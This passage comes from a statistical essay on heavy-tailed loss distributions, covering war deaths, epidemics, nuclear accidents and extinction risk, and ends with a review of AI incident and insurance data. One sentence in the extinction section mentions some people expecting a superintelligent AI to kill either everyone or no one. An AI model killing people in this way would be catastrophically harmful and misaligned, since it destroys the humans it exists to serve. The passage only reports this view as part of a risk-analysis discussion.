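L + (1 − L/H) · ∫ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ) · e^(−w/H) dw, with w running from 0 to infinity.

Without the factor e^(−w/H), the integral would be the ordinary mean excess of a GPD, which can be infinite. The factor is close to 1 for excesses much smaller than H and shrinks towards zero for larger ones, so the integral is always finite. Cirillo and Taleb write the result in closed form as

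L + (H − L) · e^c · c^(1/ξ) · Γ(1 − 1/ξ, c), where c = σ/(ξH)

and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. Applied to the disasters that kill at least 10,000 people, this approach gives a mean of about 140,000 deaths for α = 1 and 15.8 million for α = 0.5, between the figures for truncation and capping.

Cirillo and Taleb tested the method on 1,000 simulated losses from a truncated Pareto with α = 0.8, a minimum of 100 and a limit of 100 million. A GPD fitted to the sample had ξ = 1.22, which wrongly implied an infinite mean. The true mean was 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, and the shadow mean was much closer at 5,922, but they had given the method the true limit. They could not have estimated that limit from the sample, because half of all such samples contain no loss above about 900,000, less than a hundredth of the limit. If the limit had been 10 million, the losses would have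 looked much the same, but the true mean would have been about 3,600.

### Two thousand years of war

For the adjusted tolls, Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at 145,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.59 both before and after the transformation, with a standard error of 0.13. For the unadjusted tolls, they set the threshold at 25,000 deaths, which left 331 conflicts above it, and estimated ξ at 1.50 with a standard error of 0.12. All three estimates are at least four standard errors above 1.

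The average recorded toll above the threshold was 17.7 million after adjustment. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a shadow mean of 36.9 million, 2.08 times the recorded average. Across thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million deaths, the ratio ranged from 1.85 to 2.88. Raising the upper limit H to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million. A recorded average usually falls below the true mean when the tail is this heavy, because most records lack the rare events that account for much of the mean.

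The exact ratio is much less certain than whether it exceeds 1. Putting the published ξ and σ into the formula gives a shadow mean of about 30.5 million, not 36.9 million, which would lower the ratio to 1.7. Uncertainty about ξ matters more. With the median excess held fixed, varying ξ across its 95% interval, from 1.34 to 1.84, raises the shadow mean from about 16 million, slightly below the recorded average, to about 52 million.

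Errors in individual death tolls have little effect on the estimate of ξ. Historians' estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for example, range from 8 million to 36 million deaths. But when Cirillo and Taleb drew each conflict's toll at random between its lowest and highest estimates, ξ hardly changed. They also ran 100,000 trials in which they randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them. It fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest.

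These checks keep the adjustment for population, which makes the Three Kingdoms wars six times as deadly as the Second World War, although their unadjusted toll was about half as high. The adjustment assumes that a war in a larger world would kill the same share of people, which is doubtful for a regional war. The estimates also depend on how historians define a war. Cirillo and Taleb point out that the name "Mongol invasions" covers many campaigns over two centuries, and that such grouping is more common for older periods. The estimates also treat all 2,000 years as one process, so their accuracy depends on whether large wars have become rarer.

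### Extinction and the end of the tail

An upper limit affects the probability of extinction differently from the mean. Suppose that some undertaking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Extinction alone then accounts for 800,000 expected deaths. A calculation from an online debate about extinction risk adds the smaller disasters by assuming that deaths follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.60, a value taken from battle deaths in wars. The smallest possible toll is then

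8 billion × (1/10,000)^(1/1.60) = 25.3 million,

and the expected toll is 1.60/0.60 times as high, or about 67 million. Capping the distribution at 8 billion lowers the expected toll by only 2%.

The figure of 67 million depends heavily on α. The α of 1.60 used here corresponds to a ξ of 0.625. Cirillo and Taleb's similar-looking 1.59 is a value of ξ, and it corresponds to an α of 0.63. With their tail, the same extinction risk implies a smallest toll of about 3,500 deaths and a capped mean of about 2.2 million.

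The calculation also assumes that the undertaking is certain to kill at least 25.3 million people, which anyone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction is unlikely to believe. For higher risks, the calculation can give impossible probabilities. If extinction has a probability of 6%, a tail with α = 1.60 gives a 239% probability of losing at least a tenth of the population. To keep that probability from exceeding 100%, α could be at most 1.22 over that range. Some participants in the debate expect a superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one, and such a hazard has no intermediate death tolls from which to extrapolate.

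Critics of such extrapolations argue that a power law overstates the risk of extinction. It makes a move from 8 billion deaths to 16 billion as likely as a move from 4 billion to 8 billion, although only the second is possible. In their view the real tail must therefore fall faster than a power law as it nears the limit. Besides truncation, one way to model this is a *tapered* Pareto, which multiplies the power law by an exponential:

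P(X > x) = (L/x)^α · e^(−(x − L)/θ).

Here θ is the level at which the decline speeds up. A tapered tail has a finite mean for any α, but it still gives a small probability to tolls above 8 billion, which we can count as extinction. The table compares four versions of the tail for disasters that kill at least 25.3 million people, with α = 1.60 and, for the tapered tail, θ = 2 billion.

| Tail | More than 10% of people die | More than 50% | More than 90% | Everyone dies |
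|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | 1 in 251 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8,400 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Truncated | 1 in 258 | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 54,000 | 0 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 1 in 273 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 38,000 | 0 |
| Tapered | 1 in 370 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 305,000 | 1 in 540,000 |

The critics are right that an untreated power law cannot hold beyond the limit, but the tail need not thin out before reaching it. The probability of exactly 8 billion deaths can be above zero even though more than 8 billion is impossible. An asteroid large enough to kill 16 billion people would kill all 8 billion, and the capped tail describes such a hazard correctly. Truncation and the logarithmic transformation give extinction a probability of zero by construction, so neither is evidence that extinction is unlikely.

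Which tail is more realistic depends on what happens as a disaster grows. An epidemic may slow down as survivors become fewer and more isolated, and a war may end when the armies can no longer fight. Either would produce a tapered tail. If the early deaths destroy food supplies or medical care that survivors depend on, the tail could stay heavy up to the limit.

Death records can hardly distinguish a capped tail from a tapered one. The largest death toll in Cirillo and Taleb's data is 19% of the world population, and at 10% the two tails differ only by a factor of 1.5. Separating them by two standard errors, by counting disasters above 10%, would require a record of about 8,000 disasters that each killed at least 25 million people. Some critics reply that the distribution of yearly conflict deaths, as a share of the population, already falls faster than a power law at the upper end of the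 record. But a pattern in yearly totals need not hold for the tolls of single wars, which can last for decades, and it would still have to continue far beyond the data.

Research on mechanisms could help more, for example on how transmission changes as an epidemic spreads or how many people live beyond the reach of a given hazard. Records of islands or villages that lost most of their inhabitants could show whether death rates tend to level off before reaching 100%, although these places can receive outside help that would not exist in a global catastrophe.

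Until such evidence exists, a forecaster has to give some weight to each tail, and the heaviest one dominates the average, as it did when ξ was uncertain. If the tapered tail gets 90% of the weight and the capped tail gets 10%, the probability of extinction in the example is about 1 in 86,000, and the capped tail accounts for 86% of that probability.

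## Whether past and future losses follow one distribution

A GPD fitted to past losses describes future ones only if both follow the same distribution. Using the fit to estimate future losses therefore assumes that the process that produces losses does not change, that the losses are independent of one another, and that the largest losses arise in the same way as the smaller ones. Any of these assumptions can be false even when a GPD fits the recorded losses well.

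### When the rate of losses changes

In the industry example (50 losses above $10 million in ten years, σ = 8, ξ = 0.5), the rate has so far been a constant five losses a year. If the rate instead doubles every year, about 25 of the 50 losses occurred in the last year and fewer than two in the first five years combined, and the industry should expect 50 next year.

| Assumption about the rate | Expected losses above $10 million next year | Expected in five years' time | Probability of a loss above $1 billion next year |
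|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at the ten-year average | 5 | 5 | 0.13% |
| Growth stops now | 25 | 25 | 0.63% |
| Doubling continues | 50 | 800 | 1.3% |

The severity distribution is the same in all three rows.

A time-varying model lets the parameters depend on the year t. The yearly rate of losses above x becomes

λ(x, t) = λ(t) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ(t))^(−1/ξ),

where a common choice is λ(t) = e^(a + bt) and σ(t) = e^(c + dt), so that frequency and scale each grow or shrink by a constant percentage a year. Doubling λ doubles the rate of losses at every level. Doubling σ has a larger effect in the far tail, where it multiplies the rate by nearly 2^(1/ξ). With ξ = 0.5, losses above $1 billion become 3.9 times as frequent.

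Where good data exist, an analyst can replace the time trend with a measure of exposure, such as the number of insured houses or operating reactors. The rate is then λ(t) = r · E(t), where E is the exposure and r is the rate per unit of exposure. If losses double only because the number of customers doubles, r is constant and the analyst can forecast from the expected number of customers. But a badly chosen measure creates a false trend. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) gives the example of dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of nations that could fight. A world of 100 nations has 4,950 pairs and a world of 200 has 19,900, so a constant number of wars would look like a 75% decline.

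To test for a trend in the rate of losses, the analyst fits the model with and without the growth term b and compares the likelihoods. If adding b raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.92, the test rejects a constant rate at the 5% level. Such tests can miss large changes in short records. With 50 losses over ten years, the standard error of b is about 0.05, so the test would miss growth of 10% a year about half the time, even though such growth would raise the rate 2.6-fold over the decade. For a change in severity to be detected as often, the scale would have to grow about fourfold over the decade, or the shape parameter ξ would have to rise by about 1.5.

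This is one reason why analysts usually keep ξ constant. Pacifici and colleagues do so in a second analysis of European climate losses, using a *proportional tail model*. In this model, the probability of an extreme loss at time t is c(t) times its long-run probability, however extreme the loss. The function c(t) can rise and fall, but ξ stays the same. Their 95% ranges for extreme losses are €3.7–33 billion for 2024 and €4–34 billion for 2025, close to the €5–37 billion they obtained by assuming a stable process. They also found that the share of recorded events that were extreme had fallen over time, while the number of extreme losses each year stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to more small and medium losses entering the record, partly through better reporting.

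A time-varying model can describe the past accurately and still give a poor forecast, because the analyst has to decide how long the trend will last. In the table, the forecast for the industry in five years' time is either 25 large losses or 800, depending entirely on that decision.

### The dispute over whether war has declined

In the mid-twentieth century, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at a constant average rate and that their death tolls follow an unchanging power law. There have been few large wars between states since 1945. Some scholars take this as a sign that the rate or the distribution has changed, while others attribute it to luck.

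Clauset tested Richardson's model on 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths and found a density exponent of 1.53, which corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9. He then classified the top quarter of wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
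| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset simulated many alternative histories to see how unusual the later peace was. He kept each war's starting year but drew its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a cluster as violent as 1914–1939. Clauset concluded that the record is consistent with an unchanging process.

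The 62% figure includes peaceful stretches anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who had predicted in 1939 that wars would become rarer could make a stricter comparison. If the 24 large wars were equally likely to fall in any year, the probability of five or fewer after 1939 would be about 10%. This is stronger evidence of a decline, but it still doesn't meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, and nobody chose 1939 in advance.

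Neither calculation is good evidence that the process stayed the same. If the rate of large wars had really halved in 1940, a test at the 5% level on 24 wars would detect the change only about 39% of the time. Clauset acknowledges the low power and estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant, or a few decades less if there were no large wars.

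The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline in violence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Taleb called the "Long Peace" a statistical illusion, and Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence* that his claim was narrower than Taleb supposed. He used the term to mean that wars between great powers and between developed states had almost disappeared since 1945. He presented this as a fact about the past that needs explaining, and denied having forecast that major wars could not happen. His argument that the peace was not just luck rests largely on evidence other than death tolls, such as the near-disappearance of territorial conquest, shorter military service and lower military spending as a share of GDP. He also accepted that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war has risen.

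Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of the shadow mean of war deaths assumes one process over 2,000 years. They later argued that the quiet period was too short to show a change. In their record, wars with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, the probability of 60 years without one is about 52%. They also examined 504 conflicts since 1500 and could not reject a constant rate. They concede that the number and size of conflicts probably fell in the 50 years after the Second World War, but consider such a short period meaningless when the gaps between the largest wars are so long.

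These tests do not refute Pinker's narrower claim. Clauset's data cover wars between any two states, and Cirillo and Taleb's also include civil wars. Peace among rich countries could coincide with more wars elsewhere, which Clauset suggests as a possible reason the global record looks stable.

Other researchers have looked for a date at which the distribution changed. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, split the record wherever this improved the fit by more than a penalty for adding another split. Their method compares the observed distributions directly, without assuming a power law. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and possible ones in the 1830s and in 1994. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found some evidence of a decline from 1947.

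Estimates of exactly when the distribution changed are unreliable. When Fagan and colleagues tested the available methods on simulated power-law data with one known change, most got even the number of changes wrong. Only 32% of the changes reported by the best method were within eight wars of the true one. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds data on how often certain words appear in books to try to date the change more precisely. This helps only if word use and battle deaths changed at the same time, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

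The dispute matters less to the probability of another huge war than its intensity suggests. Clauset estimates a 43% probability of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War over a century, assuming no change in the rate or severity of wars. If the rate had halved and severity had stayed the same, the probability would be about 25%. A fall in ξ could reduce it much further, but two centuries of wars include too few large ones to establish whether ξ has changed.

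### Epidemics since 1600

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) applied a GPD with a changing frequency to 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It measured severity by *intensity*, the number of deaths divided by the world population and by the epidemic's duration in years. Deaths and duration were both known for 182 epidemics. For most of the others, the historical record showed only that they had killed fewer than 10,000 people, or only that they had occurred.

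A GPD fitted to the 151 epidemics above a threshold of 0.001 deaths per thousand people a year has an estimated shape ξ of 1.40 and scale σ of 0.0113. The most intense epidemic on record, the influenza of 1918–1920, reached 5.7 deaths per thousand a year. Under this fit, a randomly chosen epidemic, including those below the threshold, has about a 0.35% probability of being at least that intense.

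Marani and colleagues estimated the frequency separately for 20-year windows of the record. In a year with n epidemics, the probability that at least one exceeds intensity i is 1 − P(i)^n, where P(i) is the probability that a single epidemic does not exceed i. They averaged this probability over the years in each window.

| Conditions | Average time between epidemics as intense as 1918–1920 |
|---|---|
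| Around 1918 | 91 years |
| 2000–2019 | 400 years |
| If diseases emerge three times as often as in 2000–2019 | 127 years |
| Constant-rate model fitted to yearly maxima | 235 years |

The first two rows differ only because the number of epidemics differed. The figures imply about three a year around 1918 and 0.7 a year in 2000–2019. A constant-rate model gives a figure between the two and fits neither period.

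Marani and colleagues give a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years for the 400-year estimate. They obtained it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%, so it reflects errors in the historical figures but not the uncertainty from having few epidemics. With 151 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2. Moving ξ by one standard error in each direction while holding the median excess fixed gives a range of about 250 to 720 years, already wider than the published interval.

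The assumption that severity stays the same is harder to defend. Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and therefore everything after 1945. Their severity distribution describes epidemics without modern medicine, but they combine it with the number of outbreaks in 2000–2019. Medicine may have reduced both severity and frequency, while air travel may have increased them. Marani and colleagues attribute part of the variation in frequency to changes in how people monitored and reported disease, mainly in the early centuries.

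The often-quoted 38% lifetime probability of a pandemic like COVID-19 is for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 actually was. That higher intensity is an estimate of how bad COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and similar measures. For its actual intensity of 0.33 per thousand a year, the model gives an average interval of 59 years, and so a probability of about 82% over a century.

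Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, had also found an extremely heavy tail, using total deaths in 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution fits the same data equally well. His power-law fit started at about 33,000 deaths and had a tail index of 0.344, but the index rose as he raised the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. He also simulated 72 lognormal epidemics and reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as evidence of a power law. The lognormal offered no significant improvement over the power law only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) repeats the criticism and adds that the lognormal's mean is finite.

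Corral's power law implies that one in 35 epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people would kill more than a billion, while his lognormal implies about one in 240. These estimates differ by a factor of seven for a death toll that no recorded epidemic has reached.

Corral's criticism does not apply directly to the work of Marani and colleagues, who used a different record and a different measure of severity. They found ξ to be stable for thresholds from 0.0005 to 0.02 deaths per thousand people a year. But the 1918 influenza was 285 times as intense as the highest of those thresholds, so ξ could look stable over that range even if the tail becomes lighter further out. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolate beyond the record to estimate that pandemics killing most of humanity would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average if a vaccine took one year to develop. Killing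 half the population in a year would require an intensity nearly 90 times the highest on record.

### Losses that come in clusters

Large losses are often not independent. One storm can damage many factories, and one software flaw can affect many companies in the same week. If the 50 losses in the industry example came in ten groups of five with a common cause, the average would still be five a year, but several large losses could occur at once. If losses above $100 million were independent, one would occur about every 8.8 years. If each came with four others of similar size, five would occur together about every 44 years, and an insurer with enough capital for only one could fail.

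Clustering also reduces the information in a sample. If the five losses in a group are almost the same size, four of them add little information about the tail. In the extreme case, 50 losses are only as informative as ten independent ones, and the standard error of ξ rises from 0.21 to 0.47. An analyst who overlooks this will publish confidence intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

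The usual tests use the timing of events. If they are independent and occur at a constant rate, the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution, and the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. A variance well above the mean suggests clustering, but a changing rate also raises the variance. The ten large wars of 1914–1939 could be a cluster in an otherwise stable process or a period when the process was different.

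The standard remedy is *declustering*. The analyst treats exceedances separated by less than a chosen gap as one cluster, keeps only the largest in each cluster, and fits the GPD to those maxima. The *extremal index* is the reciprocal of the average cluster size, so it equals 1 for independent losses and 0.2 when clusters average five losses. To estimate total losses rather than the largest single loss, the analyst also has to model each cluster's total loss.

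The gap has to be long enough to separate independent events but short enough to leave a usable sample. Meteorology suggests a few days for storms, but there is no natural choice for wars. Cirillo and Taleb consider splitting long conflicts into periods of at most 25 years, but question why the limit should be 25 rather than 17. Their finding that large wars arrive at random and their estimate of ξ both depend on how historians group battles into wars. Marani and colleagues similarly merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, wherever they occurred.

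Declustering also cannot account for a common cause that has not yet caused any losses. If every company in the industry began using the same supplier last year, ten years of independent losses would be no evidence that a failure at the supplier would affect only one company.

### Mixtures of mechanisms

The record of one hazard can contain losses from several mechanisms, each with its own tail. If a fraction w of losses comes from mechanism B and the rest from mechanism A, then

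P(X > x) = (1 − w) · P_A(X > x) + w · P_B(X > x).

The mechanism with the heavier tail produces most of the losses above a high enough threshold, however small w is. Suppose that 98% of the industry's losses above $10 million have the usual ξ of 0.5 and that 2% come from another mechanism with the same scale but ξ = 1. The second mechanism would produce about one of the 50 recorded losses, but 39% of all losses above $1 billion and 86% of those above $10 billion. That one recorded loss would probably be of ordinary size, so nobody could identify the second mechanism from it.

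If the causes of the losses are known, the analyst can fit a separate tail for each cause. Hydrologists, for example, can separate snowmelt floods from storm floods. But splitting the sample makes each estimate less precise. Two groups of 25 losses would each have a standard error for ξ of 0.30. If the causes are unknown, the analyst has to infer them from the sizes of the losses alone, and a mixture of light tails can look exactly like one heavy tail, as it did for the pooled bank losses.

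Data on how individual events grow can provide better evidence. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and calculated an escalation factor by dividing each year's deaths by the previous year's. In civil wars, a tenfold increase was about as likely as a tenfold decrease. Simulated wars grew large enough to match the record only when they included such escalation. These simulations reproduced the sizes of civil wars and, with more intense fighting, the sizes of interstate wars over a 200-year period. Duration alone explains little of a war's size. For example, a conflict in Ethiopia had lasted 25 years by 2008 with an estimated 650 deaths.

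These results support the assumption that large wars begin like small ones and become large through repeated escalation. But civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to become less intense the following year, which limits their size. A GPD fitted mainly to small civil wars would overstate how large civil wars can become. Clauset and colleagues found no such limit for interstate wars, but they had only 97 escalation factors from 18 wars.

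### Dragon kings and nuclear accidents

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and other extremes, uses the term *dragon king* for an event too large to belong to the same tail distribution as other events. He attributes such events to a separate mechanism, often a self-reinforcing one, that takes over once an event passes a certain point. If he is right, extrapolating from smaller events would underestimate how often the largest ones occur.

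A simple test compares the two largest events. Under a Pareto tail, the probability that the largest is at least r times the second largest is r^(−α), whatever the number of events. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, where the ratio is almost six and α is 1.4, this probability is about 8%, so the gap is unusual but not enough to establish a different mechanism. With the same ratio and α = 0.5, the probability would be 41%. The heavier the tail of the ordinary events, the more extreme a dragon king has to be before a test can detect it. People also tend to run the test after a shocking event, which makes a small p-value less surprising.

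The best-known application is *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), in which Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Sornette analysed nuclear accidents by cost and by radiation released. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, falling to about 0.003 per operating reactor per year. The severity distribution had already changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became extremely heavy, with α between 0.5 and 0.6. They concluded that the largest accidents belonged to a separate runaway regime.

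If the estimates are right, a model with constant ξ would not have captured the most important change. Safety measures could plausibly produce this pattern by stopping most accidents early while doing little about the few that get out of control. But more complete recording of small accidents after Three Mile Island would also lower the median.

The claim about dragon kings is weaker. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the 173 other accidents combined, but this does not show that they were different, because a Pareto tail with α = 0.55 would produce at least that much concentration in roughly one in three such records. Two accidents are also too few to estimate the severity distribution of a separate regime. The physical evidence is more informative, because engineers can examine how a reactor loses cooling and whether the damage then accelerates.

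### Mechanisms that have not yet produced an event

A GPD fit contains no information about a mechanism that has not yet caused a recorded loss, because σ and ξ are estimated only from recorded losses. The theorem that justifies the GPD, however, concerns the true tail, which includes every mechanism that could produce a loss.

Suppose the industry faces, in addition to its ordinary losses, a new kind of failure that occurs once in 200 years on average and always costs more than $1 billion. A ten-year record has a 95% chance of containing no such failure. An analyst with a record like that could estimate the distribution of ordinary losses perfectly and still report that billion-dollar losses occur once in 790 years, when the true figure is once in 160. No goodness-of-fit test, threshold plot or confidence interval would reveal the error, because they all use the same 50 losses.

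The absence of such failures sets an upper bound on their rate. If the rate has been constant, T years without a failure rule out rates above about 3/T per year at the 95% confidence level. Ten years without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about one every three years. If the failure became possible only a year ago, the bound is about three a year.

Analysts have to estimate the rate of such a failure from other evidence, such as engineering analysis, experiments or near misses, and can then add it to the rate from the GPD. If experts think the new failure occurs between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, the industry should expect a billion-dollar loss between once in 89 and once in 730 years. More data on ordinary losses would barely narrow that range.

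## What records of AI incidents say about severity

To fit a GPD, an analyst needs a list of losses in one unit. Insurers lack the data on the frequency and severity of AI losses that they need for pricing, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The available records are a growing set of public databases that count incidents and lawsuits, and a few confirmed insurance claims.

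### What enters the databases

The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to a report on AI losses by the insurer Allianz Commercial, cited in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). These figures don't show how severe the incidents were, because a count gives a ten-dollar loss the same weight as a death.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that academic and nonprofit databases rely solely on public information, which it describes as biased in many ways and not detailed enough for pricing insurance. (Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems.) An incident must attract attention to enter such a database, so a costly error that a company settles privately may never appear.

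Some entries describe only potential harm, with no actual loss. For example, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *AI and Blockchain in Finance* (2026), an AI-generated summary of experts' warnings about algorithmic errors and herd behaviour in financial markets.

Other databases classify incidents in detail but don't record the size of the losses. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, labels each incident with one of four risk levels, one or more subjects, and a cause. The cause label shows whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The risk levels come from the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems largely by their use, so a "high risk" label doesn't indicate a large loss.

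Lawsuits come closer to measuring severity because claimants usually ask for money. *Navigating AI Litigation and Risk* (2025), from the AI risk underwriter Armilla, introduced a database of them. However, Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) notes that a lawsuit in progress mainly shows what kinds of allegation people make. Trout and colleagues add that many cases settle out of court and others take months or years to resolve. The amount paid may therefore stay secret even when the amount claimed is public.

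Analysts sometimes combine records of incidents with records of lawsuits. For example, Swiss Re's *Growing number of AI incidents* draws on both the AI Incident Database and the AI Litigation Database. But the two types of record cover different harms. Misinformation dominates the incidents and intellectual property dominates the lawsuits, according to RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

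A tail fitted to lawsuits would therefore largely describe copyright disputes. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds, according to EconoFact. In a record of 50 losses above $1 million, this settlement alone would add 0.15 to the Hill estimate of ξ. But it arose from how Anthropic obtained training material, so it is weak evidence of how much damage a malfunctioning AI system can do.

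### Losses in insurers' files

Insurers know how much they have paid in claims, but they often don't know whether AI was involved. Allianz says it is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including vehicle accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. It expects such cases could cost the insurance industry about $100 million. On current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers.

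Many other AI losses may sit in the files under older headings. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, give the examples of an invented legal citation, which may look like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive, which may look like ordinary crime. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. (An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision.)

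The size of the record also depends on what counts as an AI loss. Allianz proposes four categories:

- *Direct* losses, where an AI system is the main cause.
- *AI-related* losses, where AI is a material factor but the loss arises from something wider, such as a company's exaggerated claims about its AI.
- *AI-accelerated* losses, where criminals use AI for fraud or cyberattacks.
- *AI-dependency* losses, where something else causes the initial failure but a company's reliance on AI makes it last longer or cost more.

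An analyst who included all four would combine mechanisms that could easily have different tails. Allianz calls the confirmed losses the "tip of the iceberg", which is plausible given how insurers classify claims. But Allianz sells insurance and may benefit if the risk seems large, and nobody can yet check the size of the unconfirmed losses.

### Counting incidents is not measuring losses

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in *Understanding AI risk*. He estimated that the number of cases grows by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. The number doubles every 2.7 years at the lower rate and every 1.4 years at the higher rate. After five years, the higher rate would give three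 times as many cases as the lower rate.

Eling warns against treating these figures as actuarial loss estimates, because they also reflect reporting patterns, wider use of AI and changes in what the databases cover. Better reporting of small incidents can make severity appear to fall, as may have happened in the record of European climate losses.

Eling also found that the rate of physical harm in the OECD data was more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. That rate is closer to a measure of severity, but it does not distinguish a bruise from a death. The difference may be partly due to the systems' tasks, because a vehicle can injure people in ways that a chatbot cannot.

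### Incidents per unit of use

AI incidents can be expected to increase as people use AI more, so Trout and colleagues report an index of usage alongside an index of incidents. Trout's company built both from public data. The incident index draws on incident databases, litigation and AI companies' own disclosures about misuse. The usage index draws on the number of messages people send, business spending on AI models, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) that models process.

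From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold while usage rose about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues attribute the fall to more reliable technology and to users learning where it works.

They say the result holds up in sensitivity tests, but they consider the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. They also describe the indices as fragile because they combine so many different phenomena. The result also depends on the unit used, because an agent may consume far more tokens on a task than a chatbot does, so spending and token volume can grow faster than the number of tasks. Incidents per task fell by 56% if the number of tasks only tripled each year, and did not fall if it doubled.

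Even if real, the 80% fall is only in the frequency of incidents per unit of use. The total number of incidents still quadrupled, so if their severity distribution stayed the same, losses above any given level also became four times as common. A fairly small increase in severity would also cancel the per-use improvement in the far tail. If the tail index is 2, every loss would only have to become 2.2 times as large.

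### Whether the largest losses are growing

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst AI incidents are becoming more severe, which they describe as "signs of thickening tails". They base this on individual cases, not on the indices. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honour. In 2025, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false claims in its AI search results. By 2026, families were bringing a growing number of wrongful-death suits over AI systems. Trout and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that AI systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability and safety.

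It is reasonable to expect a single error to do more damage as people give AI systems more consequential work. The cases are weaker evidence, because Trout and colleagues selected them and do not show that the Air Canada refund was the costliest AI failure of 2022. The number of incidents was also growing, which tends to raise the largest loss even if the distribution of severity stays the same.

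The table shows why a rise in the largest losses is hard to interpret. It changes one parameter at a time from the industry example (50 losses above $10 million in ten years, σ = 8, ξ = 0.5).

| Change | Median of the year's largest loss | Average time between losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $37 million | 790 years |
| Four times as many losses | $80 million | 198 years |
| Scale doubled | $64 million | 204 years |
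| ξ raised from 0.5 to 1 | $60 million | 25 years |

All three changes make the worst loss of a typical year considerably larger. Only the increase in ξ makes the tail heavier, and it leads to about eight times as many billion-dollar losses as either of the other changes. An analyst who knew only the most notorious case of each year could not tell which change had occurred.

Trout's employer would benefit if companies bought more AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of Trout's employer, said legal liability was holding back the use of AI at large companies. The study's many co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. The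 company also has an interest in making the risk look manageable, as any insurer does. Still, its stake in selling insurance is a reason to want independent severity data before accepting the claim about tails.

### Serious events with no agreed size

In July 2026, there were at least two possible severity figures for the Wolf River lawsuit. Trout and colleagues put the lost contracts at tens of millions of dollars, while PYMNTS reported that the suit sought at least $110 million. A court could also award nothing. In the industry example, a loss above $30 million occurs about once a year and a loss above $110 million about once in ten years. Recording the amount claimed instead of a $30 million loss would make a roughly annual event look like one that happens about once a decade.

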